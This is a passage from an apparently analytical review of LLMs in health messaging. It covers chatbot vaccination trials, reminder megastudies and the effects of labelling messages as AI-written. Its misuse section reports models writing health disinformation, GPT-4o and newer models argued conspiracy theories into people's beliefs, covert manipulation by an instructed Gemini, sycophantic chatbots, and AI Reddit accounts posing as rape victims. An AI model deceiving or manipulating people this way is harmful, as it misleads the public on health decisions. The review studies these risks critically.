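After adjusting for differences between the families, Hou and colleagues estimate that parents with the chatbot were 3.85 times as likely to vaccinate or book an appointment as those with usual care (95% confidence interval 2.48 to 5.97). Most of this difference comes from bookings, which only the parents reported because the area had no shared appointment system. The researchers checked vaccinations against official records, which showed 17 in the chatbot group and one in the usual-care group.

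A gap of 17 to one is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. Parents in the same class talk to each other and tend to act alike, so 15 of them provide less information than 15 unrelated parents would. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + (14.8 - 1) \times 0.113 \approx 2.6,$$

where $m$ is the average number of parents per class and $\rho$ is how strongly outcomes in a class go together. The trial's $\rho$ of 0.113 is for bookings and vaccinations combined. If it also holds for vaccinations alone, the chatbot added 1.2 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.3.

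### Bookings rose but willingness did not

Willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, and the difference between them was not significant. This is surprising because the researchers counted every parent who had booked or gone ahead with vaccination as "strongly willing", which should have raised the chatbot group's score. If they had measured only willingness, they would have concluded that the chatbot did not work.

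The most likely explanation is that most parents were already willing. In the usual-care group, about 70% said they would vaccinate their daughter, but fewer than 2% had her vaccinated or booked an appointment within two weeks. A chatbot can raise bookings in such a group by getting willing parents to act, without persuading any who are opposed.

The measure was also crude because it combined "willing" with "strongly willing", so a parent who moved from one to the other showed no change. A question about booking within the next month, answered from 0 to 100, might have detected the difference. The result is therefore more a reason to be cautious about general questions on willingness than about intentions as such.

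Intentions can mislead in the other direction too, as they did with the booster texts. They may overstate a message's effect when people agree but don't act, and understate it when people already agreed but needed help or a prompt.

Willingness was originally a joint main outcome of the Chinese trial, but the researchers made it secondary after they gained access to vaccination records. Such a change can hide a disappointing result, but they reported willingness in full and settled the final plan in February 2024, around the time formal enrolment began, although a pilot study had started in January.

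### What else could explain the bookings

About 19% of the parents who enrolled dropped out or gave follow-up answers that the researchers could not match to their first survey. The share was almost the same in both groups, so the missing data are unlikely to explain the result. If none of the missing parents vaccinated or booked, the rates would be 5.7% with the chatbot and 1.5% without. Even if none of the missing chatbot parents had vaccinated or booked, about 73 of the 324 missing usual-care parents would need to have done so to close the gap.

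A bigger problem is that only the chatbot group received reminders, in the form of a link every four days. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this alone may have kept the vaccine on parents' minds. Of the 1,294 parents in that group, 1,051 had a confirmed exchange with the chatbot, and 69 of these (6.6%) vaccinated or booked. Among the other 243, 23 (9.5%) did (calculated from the published counts). That difference could be chance, but the rate among parents with no confirmed use was clearly higher than the 1.8% in usual care.

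Some of those 243 may have used the chatbot but entered a relative's details or mistyped their own. But if many of them never opened the chatbot, something else must have prompted them, such as the repeated links or talk among parents in the class.

The chatbot also combined persuasion with practical help, since its database covered prices, clinic locations and how to book. It led many more parents to consult a health professional, who may have done some of the persuading. The Communication Initiative describes a trial with 249,705 people in Argentina which showed that practical help can work without an LLM. The trial's WhatsApp chatbot told people whether they were due a COVID-19 booster, found the nearest vaccination centre and prompted them to make a plan. It raised vaccination more than one-way reminders did.

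Parents who logged in more than twice were about twice as likely to book or vaccinate as those who used the chatbot less. Parents who chose the nurse were also about twice as likely to do so as those who chose the expert. Hou and colleagues conclude that the nurse was more effective, but parents chose how often to log in and whom to talk to, and those about to book may have come back with more questions. The number of questions parents asked made no detectable difference to whether they booked or vaccinated.

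The trial also does not show that the chatbot was better than official text. Its answers came from official information, and the usual-care parents received nothing new to read. The trial could have measured how much the AI added by sending a third group links to the same information on ordinary web pages, every four days, with the same booking details.

Two weeks was also too short to see how many bookings led to vaccinations. Waits for the preferred vaccine were so long that parents could often only book in that time, so the 1.3% probably understates the eventual effect. If families later cancelled, the 7.1% is too high.

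### Three chatbot studies in Hong Kong

A research group in Hong Kong has tested chatbots for flu vaccination, pneumococcal vaccination and HIV self-testing. Only the flu study used an LLM to write the answers, and it had the weakest design of the three.

In *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Tsang and colleagues (2025) gave 45 people aged 65 or older a month's access to an app that used GPT-4o and a database of questions and answers about the flu vaccine. Within three months, 15 of them (33%) got vaccinated, compared with 8 of 55 people (15%) in a separate survey of older adults. Everyone who reported being vaccinated sent a photo of the receipt.

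The researchers had no funding for a randomised trial, and the two groups differed in more than the app. People in the app group had agreed to try a tool about flu vaccination, while 14 other eligible people had refused. The comparison group had agreed only to a health survey. The app group had an extra telephone interview about the vaccine, and nine of its 15 vaccinations came after that interview, when access to the app had ended. The adjusted odds of vaccination were 2.72 times as high with the app, but the confidence interval starts at 1.01, so with one fewer vaccination in the app group, the result would probably not have been statistically significant.

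Intention to get vaccinated rose from 40% to 67% in the app group, although attitudes to the vaccine did not change. Nobody measured intention in the comparison group, so the rise could have come from the season or the interviews.

In *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a randomised trial with 374 people. The vaccine protects against a common cause of pneumonia and is free for older people in Hong Kong. One group received a chatbot that first asked people how ready they were to get vaccinated. Those with no plans saw a video on the risks of the disease, and those considering it saw one on safety. Those ready to get vaccinated received details of nearby hospitals and chose a time and place. The other group received a video with the same information as the government's campaign.

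A year after the programme ended, 29.4% of the first group and 18.7% of the second had been vaccinated, again confirmed by receipts. This is good evidence that tailoring combined with practical help can increase vaccination more than standard official information does. The trial did not test AI writing, because people had prepared the videos and answers, and the chatbot chose answers by matching keywords. More people completed at least one session of the tailored programme than of the standard one (80% against 58%), so part of its advantage may have come from holding their attention.

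In *Chatbot-Delivered Real-Time Support to Improve HIV Self-Testing Rates*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) offered free HIV self-testing kits to 531 men who have sex with men. Either a chatbot or a human counsellor then guided them through the test online, a job that trained staff normally do. The chatbot processed ordinary language but followed a set sequence of counselling steps. Over six months, 81.2% of the chatbot group and 85.7% of the counsellor group said they had tested themselves.

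The researchers decided beforehand to call the chatbot "non-inferior" if they could rule out a shortfall of more than 10 points. Their interval runs from 9.8 points lower to 0.8 higher, which narrowly meets that test. They label it a 95% interval, but the published counts give those limits for a 90% interval. An ordinary 95% interval would run from about 10.8 points lower to 1.8 higher and would not meet the test. Their rule allowed a 90% interval, so the finding of non-inferiority stands.

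Counselling reached 91% of the chatbot's users, compared with 63% of those who had to book time with a person. But both groups had watched a promotional video and could get a free kit, so the trial provides little evidence on whether a chatbot can persuade people to test.

### What ordinary reminders achieve

Short text messages written by people produce a small but well-measured increase in vaccination. *A megastudy of text-based nudges encouraging patients to get vaccinated* (2021) tested 19 kinds of text message on 47,306 US patients with upcoming doctor's appointments. On average, the messages raised flu vaccination by about 2 percentage points, a relative increase of 5%. The most successful version reminded patients twice that a flu shot was reserved for them.

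Texts in that study worked better when they resembled what patients expect from a doctor's office, and worse when they were surprising, casual or interactive. An agency that asks an LLM for a livelier reminder may therefore get one that readers enjoy but that is less effective.

*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) covered 3,662,548 customers of the US pharmacy chain CVS in autumn 2022. Among those who received no reminder, 5.09% got the new COVID-19 booster at CVS within 30 days. Two reminders a week apart raised this by 1.05 percentage points on average, almost the same as the 1.1 points in the Californian booster trials. The reminders also raised flu vaccination by 0.34 points, although they did not mention flu.

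The best of the eight sets of reminders beat the worst by only 0.26 points, about a quarter of the average effect of sending any reminders. Patients who were offered a free taxi ride to the pharmacy were no more likely to get the booster than those who received the basic text, although experts and the public had expected the ride to help most. The three best sets suggested a specific appointment, reported high infection rates nearby or appeared to come from the patient's own pharmacy team.

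This leaves little room for better wording, whether a person or an AI writes the message. However, all eight versions told patients that a booster was recommended and "waiting for you", so they may have differed less from each other than a fresh set of drafts would. An LLM could conceivably write a message with a different approach.

The Chinese chatbot raised confirmed vaccinations by 1.2 percentage points in two weeks, about as much as these texts did. The vaccines, prices and populations differed too much for a proper comparison, but the similar gains help put the "3.85 times" ratio in perspective. That ratio is large partly because so few parents in usual care did anything.

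Reminders seem to work best on people who already mean to act. *Harnessing conversational generative artificial intelligence and natural language processing* describes a trial in Catalonia in which people who had requested a home bowel cancer test but not returned it within two weeks received a text reminder. The reminder raised the share who completed the test from 53.7% to 64.2%. In another Catalan trial, everyone who had not responded to their invitation received a text, but participation did not improve and the trial ended early.

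Changes at the clinic can raise vaccination further. According to ContagionLive's *Multicomponent Nudges Increase Influenza Immunization* (2026), a trial in 47 US clinics combined texts to patients with an automatically prepared vaccine order and feedback that compared clinicians with their colleagues. Flu vaccination rose by 5.1 percentage points. The trial tested the whole package against usual care, so the texts' share of the gain is unknown.

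### How large a trial of single messages would have to be

The pharmacy results also suggest why nobody has yet shown whether AI-written messages lead to more vaccinations than human-written ones. Suppose an AI-written reminder beat a human-written one by 0.26 points, the gap between the best and worst texts at CVS, with about 6.1% of people vaccinated. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each message would need about

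$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.061 \times 0.939}{0.0026^2} \approx 133{,}000 \text{ people}.$$

Researchers who recruit a few thousand volunteers online cannot detect a difference of that size. A pharmacy chain or a national health service could, because it already texts millions of people and holds their vaccination records. It would need to test several AI-written messages and several human-written ones, and include a group that received no message.

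A smaller trial, with about 9,000 people per message, would be enough to detect a large advantage, such as the AI's message adding one percentage point more than the human one.

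## What happens when readers are told that AI wrote the message

Most readers in the studies so far did not know who had written the message. A health agency that uses AI may want to tell people so, or have to. In most experiments on health messages, an AI label lowered readers' ratings a little. Most experiments that measured opinions detected no effect of the label, although they could have missed a small one.

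### Vaccine messages with true and false labels

In Study 3 of their GPT-3 vaccine research, Karinshak and colleagues asked 1,496 people to rate one message each, written by either GPT-3 or the CDC. They randomly labeled the messages as coming from the CDC, a doctor or AI, or gave no source, so some people saw a CDC message labeled as AI and others saw a GPT-3 message labeled as the CDC's. The table shows the messages' perceived effectiveness on a scale from 1 to 5.

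| Label | CDC text | GPT-3 text | GPT-3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.42 | 3.61 | 0.19 |
| Doctor | 3.45 | 3.47 | 0.02 |
| CDC | 3.59 | 3.50 | −0.09 |
| AI | 3.45 | 3.28 | −0.17 |
| Average (calculated) | 3.48 | 3.47 | −0.01 |

On this scale, GPT-3's messages scored clearly higher than the CDC's only when the messages were unlabelled. Karinshak and colleagues summarise the results as people rating GPT-3's messages higher except when they were labelled as coming from AI. But the CDC's messages scored slightly higher under the CDC's name, and the two sets scored almost the same under a doctor's. The ratings of argument strength fit that summary only a little better. GPT-3's average lead there was about 0.10 points, and most of it came from the unlabelled messages.

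A health agency normally publishes under its own name, so the CDC row is the most relevant to a campaign. It shows no evidence that GPT-3's drafts would have done better than the agency's usual posts.

Averaged over GPT-3's texts and the CDC's, messages labeled as AI-written scored 0.15 points lower than unlabeled ones and 0.18 points lower than those labeled as the CDC's. Both differences are statistically significant but smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. The drop came entirely from GPT-3's texts, since the CDC's posts scored about the same with an AI label as without one. A general dislike of AI should have lowered the scores of both sets. Perhaps the label made readers look harder for faults and they found more in GPT-3's writing, or perhaps the label's different effect on the two sets is due to chance, as the test for it only just reached significance.

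The researchers also dropped 120 people who could not name the source they had seen. The results therefore apply to people who notice a label, and many people would not notice one in everyday life.

Average trust was 3.98 out of 5 for doctors, 3.77 for the CDC and 3.10 for AI. Karinshak and colleagues think the lower trust in AI explains the lower ratings, because messages with an AI label scored highest after adjusting for trust (3.61, against 3.46 for the CDC label and 3.27 for doctors). But the adjustment compares people with the same level of trust in different sources. A trust score of 3.6 is above average for AI but below average for doctors, so the adjusted scores don't show how the public would rate AI's messages if it came to trust AI more. Trust also doesn't explain why the doctor label, which named the most trusted source, did no better than the AI label or no label.

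The labels had no significant effect on attitudes to vaccination.

### Other ratings of labelled health messages

In some studies, AI messages kept a lead even when they were labeled. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, Lim and Schmälzle (2023) tested 15 anti-vaping messages by Bloom, an open LLM, and 15 real tweets. They asked 142 young adults how much each one put them off vaping. Without labels, the AI messages scored 4.31 on a five-point scale and the tweets scored 4.18. With true labels, the AI messages scored 4.23 and the tweets 4.21. The lead shrank significantly, although neither the fall in the AI messages' score nor the rise in the tweets' score was significant by itself.

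In a second study, 183 adults picked the five best messages. People with average attitudes to AI picked about 2.6 AI messages when the messages were unlabeled and 2.1 when they were labeled (calculated from the published model). Readers saw the AI and human labels side by side, which probably drew more attention to the source than a single label would.

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a US health system's patient committee. They read replies by GPT-3.5 or doctors to imagined messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. The labels saying who wrote each reply were again sometimes false.

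Satisfaction was 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale with GPT-3.5's replies than with doctors' replies. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had written the reply or how serious the topic was. If the effects of authorship and labeling add up, an AI reply labeled as AI would still score 0.17 points above a doctor's reply labeled as human.

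The label may matter less when readers concentrate on the argument. Ji and Zhang (2026), in *Can artificial intelligence debunk health misinformation more effectively than humans?*, found that labeling corrections of health misinformation "AI-written" made them seem less persuasive, whether AI or a person had written them. The effect was smaller when the researchers made the quality of the argument more prominent.

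Not every study finds a penalty for labelling messages as AI-written. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, young people rated AI-generated adverts slightly higher than health agencies' adverts on four of five measures. Labels had no significant effect on any of the five. A quarter of the participants failed a check on the label, but excluding them gave similar results.

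AI labels seem to weaken personal medical advice more clearly. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people identical advice in imagined cases. When the label named AI, people found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it. A label naming both a doctor and AI also lowered the ratings.

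*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,502 Americans found advice more credible from a human nurse than from an "AI Nurse" or ChatGPT. But people who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI Nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. Whether the advice matched people's intuitions affected its credibility at least as much as the source did.

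### Labels and changes of opinion

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels affect how much a message changes opinions. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label crediting the message to an expert AI model, some saw one crediting it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

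Support rose by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The rise was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.9 smaller to 0.8 larger). Compared with no label, the AI label changed the rise by only 0.1 points, with an interval of about 1.8 points either way. An AI label therefore probably removes at most about a fifth of the message's effect.

The penalty may be larger for some readers. Among people who believed the label, the AI label did 1.8 points worse than the human label, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Older people also responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. This matters for flu and pneumonia vaccines, which health services often promote to older adults.

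The labels in this experiment did not significantly lower readers' judgements of accuracy either, so the contrast with the vaccine ratings is less clear than it seems. Calling the model an "expert" may have limited the labels' effect, and few people had firm views on the policies.

Chatbot experiments give a similar result for a plain AI label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent one. But at least 98% of each group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added almost no information. Readers of a leaflet have fewer clues about who wrote it. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% of those who saw no label thought AI had written the message.

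A third group of chatbot users also read the chatbot's instructions, including those to persuade them and to hide that goal. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. This kind of disclosure is less risky for a health agency if the agency's purpose is already obvious, as in a leaflet headed "Get your flu vaccine".

By contrast, the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes a study in which Ballot and colleagues had 554 people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with an LLM. Belief in the theories fell, and it fell further among people who thought they were talking to a human.

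### How ratings can fall while persuasion holds up

Gallegos and colleagues suggest that LLMs' messages stay persuasive after readers learn that AI wrote them because the messages rely on evidence and logic, which can convince people whoever the author is. For example, a parent may think less of a leaflet after learning that AI wrote it, yet still believe its statement that most side effects pass within a day or two. The researchers expect disclosure to weaken messages more when they sound more personal. A story about "my daughter", for instance, would be less persuasive if readers knew the writer had no daughter.

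Another possibility is that persuasion does fall, but by too little for these experiments to detect. Suppose a label lowers ratings by 0.16 standard deviations, as the AI label did for the vaccine messages compared with no label. Suppose also that this carries over to attitudes at a rate of 0.41, the average correlation between ratings and attitudes in earlier research. Attitudes would then fall by $0.16 \times 0.41 = 0.066$ standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting that by comparing people's final answers, each group would need about

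$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.066^2} \approx 3{,}600 \text{ people}.$$

Asking people for their views beforehand, as Gallegos and colleagues did, reduces the number of participants needed. The true fall could also be smaller than this, because the correlation partly reflects people's earlier views.

The best test measures ratings and influence in the same people. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, with 2,610 people who each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measure. A warning that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong lowered participants' trust in its morality by 0.18 standard deviations. Their belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08,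 which could easily be chance.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI but do not reliably reduce its influence. However, they had decided in advance to call an effect negligible only if they could rule out a size of 0.15 or more, and the interval for the effect on influence extends to 0.19. The warning may therefore have reduced the chatbot's influence about as much as it reduced trust.

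### Disclosing AI use or concealing it

A health agency also has to consider its own reputation. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 US adults four real CDC posts, on antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. One group saw a note saying that AI had generated the posts, a second saw a note saying that AI had edited them, a third saw a note denying that AI was involved, and a fourth saw no note. A fifth group also saw no note, but afterwards read that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI for such posts and chosen not to disclose it.

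Telling people at the start that AI was involved lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, from about 6.2 to 6.0. The label "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI". Denying AI use had no significant advantage over saying nothing.

People who saw an AI note also answered fewer questions about the posts correctly. Their odds of a correct answer were 17% lower, though Long and colleagues describe this as knowing 17% less. People got 79% of the answers right on average, so this is a drop of only two or three percentage points, or about a fifth of a question out of eight.

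Telling people at the start that AI wrote the message lowered the CDC's trustworthiness score by 0.01 points out of seven, while revealing it later lowered the score by 0.51. If those figures are right, concealment is worse for trust whenever the chance of discovery is above about 2% (0.01/0.51). But given the margin of error, telling people at the start could lower the score by as much as 0.17 points. Concealment would then be worse only if the chance of discovery were above about one in three. Both calculations assume that everyone in the audience hears about any discovery and that undiscovered concealment doesn't reduce trust.

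People who were told later learned both that the CDC had used AI and that it had hidden this. Telling people at the start reduced trust only slightly, which suggests that the concealment caused most of the later loss of trust. Long and colleagues measured trust straight away, so they could not tell how long the loss would last.

Other research suggests that disclosing AI use does more harm. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 people, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust because it made the work seem less legitimate. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults were less willing to make an appointment with a doctor who used AI, even if only for administration. Disclosure may have hurt the CDC less because readers already knew the agency and could see that the posts were good.

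Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, even if telling them slightly lowers their satisfaction. In their study, 78% of people were satisfied with replies labelled as AI, compared with 81% for replies with no label.

The way an agency explains its use of AI may reduce the penalty for disclosing it. Long and colleagues cite earlier work by Altay and Gilardi in which the penalty disappeared once readers learned that AI had only helped with tasks such as making the text clearer. Most readers had assumed that AI did everything. When Cavalier and colleagues asked patients to rank five possible disclosure statements, the most popular said that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". The study did not test whether this wording kept satisfaction higher than a plain AI label. The wording would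 also mislead patients if the AI had written the whole reply and the doctor had only approved it.

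## Misuse in health communication

A health agency has a reputation to protect when it uses AI. People who spread false health claims have less to lose, and they can use many of the same models. The argument that LLMs will make health misinformation more harmful has five steps:

- LLMs can write persuasive falsehoods.
- These mislead readers at least as well as falsehoods written by people.
- They cost less to produce.
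- They reach people.
- People act on them, for example by refusing a vaccine.

Even if LLMs' false health claims are only as convincing as those people write, there may be more of them if they are much cheaper to produce. These claims do harm only if people read them and act on them, and there is less evidence about reach and behaviour than about the writing itself.

LLMs have often complied with requests for health disinformation, meaning falsehoods spread on purpose, though some models refuse far more often than others.

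### GPT-3's true and false tweets

*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) is the best-known early comparison. It used true and false tweets on 11 subjects, most of them about health, such as vaccine safety, masks and homeopathy for cancer. For each subject, some tweets were written by GPT-3 and others by real Twitter users. In an online quiz, 697 people judged whether tweets from this set of 220 were true or false. The table shows their average scores as percentages.

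| | GPT-3's tweets | Twitter users' tweets |
|---|---|---|
| True tweets that people judged true | 84% | 72% |
| False tweets that people judged true | 11% | 8% |
| All tweets that people judged correctly | 87% | 82% |

People believed false tweets slightly more often when GPT-3 had written them than when humans had, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference was four times as large for true tweets, and overall people were better at telling true from false when GPT-3 had written the tweet. Spitale and colleagues suggest that people may have believed GPT-3's tweets more often because they were easier to understand.

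People could not tell who had written what. They took 63% of the human tweets for human, and 63% of GPT-3's as well.

A quiz about false tweets puts people on their guard, so they may have been harder to fool than people scrolling through a feed. The quiz also did not measure whether the tweets changed anyone's mind, since someone who judged a tweet true may already have believed the claim. In the propaganda experiment, which did have a control group, GPT-3's unsorted articles persuaded slightly fewer people than the human originals. Together, the two studies suggest that a model from 2020 could mislead people about as well as human writers.

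### Conversations that promote conspiracy theories

More recent experiments have tested conversations. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then talked to an AI instructed to argue for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows how much belief changed, on a 0–100 scale, in the three experiments that used GPT-4o.

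| Version of GPT-4o | People | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When it was not told to be accurate, GPT-4o promoted the theories about as effectively as it argued against them. Newer models had larger effects. In a fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when promoting the theories and lowered it by 17 to 25 points when arguing against them.

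In the first experiment, arguing for the truth produced large shifts in belief more often than arguing against it, which the averages don't show. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

Most of what GPT-4o told people in favour of a theory was accurate. In the first two experiments, an automated fact-check classed about a quarter of its relevant claims as false. Even the version told to be accurate raised belief a little, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Vaccine misinformation can work the same way, for instance by listing real deaths after vaccination without saying how many would have happened anyway.

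### Whether corrections undo the damage

After the conversations that promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told people that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving it 5.8 and 3.2 points lower than before the conversations.

These conditions were close to ideal for a correction, because everybody received one immediately and it addressed exactly the claims they had just heard. Someone who reads a false post about a vaccine may see a correction weeks later or not at all.

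A correction seems to need facts but not great length. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs under several sets of instructions. Only the version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did clearly worse than the usual one. A version that used about half as many words was not detectably less effective. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), describes "backfire effects" as fairly rare, though health agencies sometimes worry that a correction will strengthen people's false beliefs.

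People were also more willing to pass on the corrections than the conspiracy theories. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would post in favour of it rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. This suggests that an AI can persuade people of something they would still be reluctant to repeat, although nobody published the posts.

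### Misleading advice from people and from AI

The conspiracy experiments had no human persuaders, so they don't show whether AI misleads people better than a person would. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, however, Claude talked people into wrong answers more often than paid human persuaders did.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to ignore an AI that keeps misleading them. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an LLM. Those who were told the correct answer after each conversation came to follow an always-right AI 67% of the time and an always-wrong AI 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-right AI persuaded participants 38% of the time and the always-wrong AI 48%.

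The questions were hard: in an earlier check, people got 47% of them right, when guessing between the two options would give 50%. Many health questions are just as hard for a layperson, who is also less likely to learn whether their answer was right. A parent who turns down a vaccine may never find out whether it would have prevented an illness.

### False health advice and invented supplements

*Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век, describes an American experiment on false health advice. The 477 adults thought they were testing a new health assistant, but they all saw versions of the same prepared dialogue, which included false claims. In one version, the assistant was chatty, made small talk and remembered earlier details. People who saw this version found the assistant less cold and mechanical, and those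 who felt that way tended to trust its answers more, including the false ones. The chatty style did not make the assistant seem more accurate or objective.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment on manipulation, included tasks on health, finance and public policy. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. In the health task, people chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. Some talked to Gemini, which secretly favoured one of them. Others turned over cards with reviews that also favoured one side, so the study compares an AI conversation with biased fixed text.

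Gemini changed more people's preferences than the cards did, but only when it was explicitly instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. When it had the same secret goal but was instructed not to deceive, it did worse than the cards at strengthening the views of people who already leaned toward the side it was promoting.

Neither version had a significant effect on health behaviour. People who talked to Gemini were about as likely as those who read the cards to give up part of a bonus for a trial supply or to ask for a health adviser. But on finance, both versions led more people to put money into their chosen investment. The health result may not extend to vaccines, because nobody in the study had heard of the supplements before or had to consider a child's safety.

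### Cheaper text and large audiences

Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that malicious actors can now produce personalised health misinformation "at negligible cost". This is plausible for writing the messages, since a model can draft a post in seconds. But a campaign also needs accounts, followers and a way to evade platform moderators, and cheaper text does less to reduce those costs.

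Some sellers of dubious cures have found large audiences. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) identified 232 Facebook accounts that publish AI-generated health content in English and Spanish and have a combined following of more than 81 million. They promote supplements and guides alongside claims that, for example, fruit can "starve cancer" or mRNA vaccines cause "turbo cancers". The number of people who read a given claim could be much smaller, because the same person may follow several accounts and followers do not see every post.

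False health advice on TikTok often comes from AI-generated doctors. *英国医学会：误导性的“AI医生”会对公共安全构成巨大威胁* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a Guardian report on research by Hallam, a digital marketing agency. Hallam classed 40% of TikTok's popular health videos as AI-generated, and the most popular ones in its search results averaged 2.5 million views. One invented doctor recommended an anti-ageing product that does not seem to exist. TikTok objected that a marketing agency with a commercial interest had done the research, and said the findings did not accurately reflect the platform. It removed the videos the Guardian sent it.

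These investigations are good evidence that AI-made health falsehoods reach people, but they don't show how many viewers believed the falsehoods or would otherwise have watched a person spread similar ones. Much of the appeal may also come from the pictures and voices rather than the wording.

Harm from chatbots is even harder to detect. Menczer points out that when an AI's health advice hurts somebody, no record exists outside the platform, users have nowhere to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. The small number of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that harm is rare.

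### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI-run accounts to reply to posts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The bots posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The discussions covered general topics, but someone could use the same method to spread health claims.

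A poster on the forum can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports how often comments earned one.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, given only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, also given facts about the poster | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
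| Human comments | 3% | 2% to 3% |

An AI guessed details such as the poster's age and politics from their old comments. Using these guesses made no detectable difference, much as in most experiments on tailored messages.

The AI comments did three to six times as well as the human ones, but the comparison favored the AI. Another AI picked each comment from 16 drafts, while the human figure covers everyone who replied, including people who made little effort. The researchers also left out posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 posts they had answered. If some kinds of reply made posters more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts would be a biased sample.

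Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the accounts also posed as people with invented personal histories, including a male rape victim and a domestic violence counsellor. Some of their success may have come from these false identities, which a human writer could also have invented, rather than from better arguments.

Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. Its rules ban undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. The researchers argued in their abstract that paid volunteers who know they are being observed may behave differently, so laboratory results may not carry over to real debates. This concern about method is fair, but it does not justify deceiving people about something as serious as rape. The team could have asked the moderators to recruit members willing to receive occasional AI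 replies without being told which replies were AI-written.

The university's ethics committee had approved the study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by that approval but gave the lead researcher a warning. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company threatened to sue. The researchers then dropped the study.

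### Whether people act on false health claims

The effect of health misinformation shrinks as the outcome gets closer to behaviour. In their consensus statement, van der Linden and colleagues conclude that misinformation has very large effects on specific beliefs, modest ones on attitudes and small ones on intentions. In one trial in the UK and the United States, five false social media posts about COVID-19 vaccines slightly reduced the number of people who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated.

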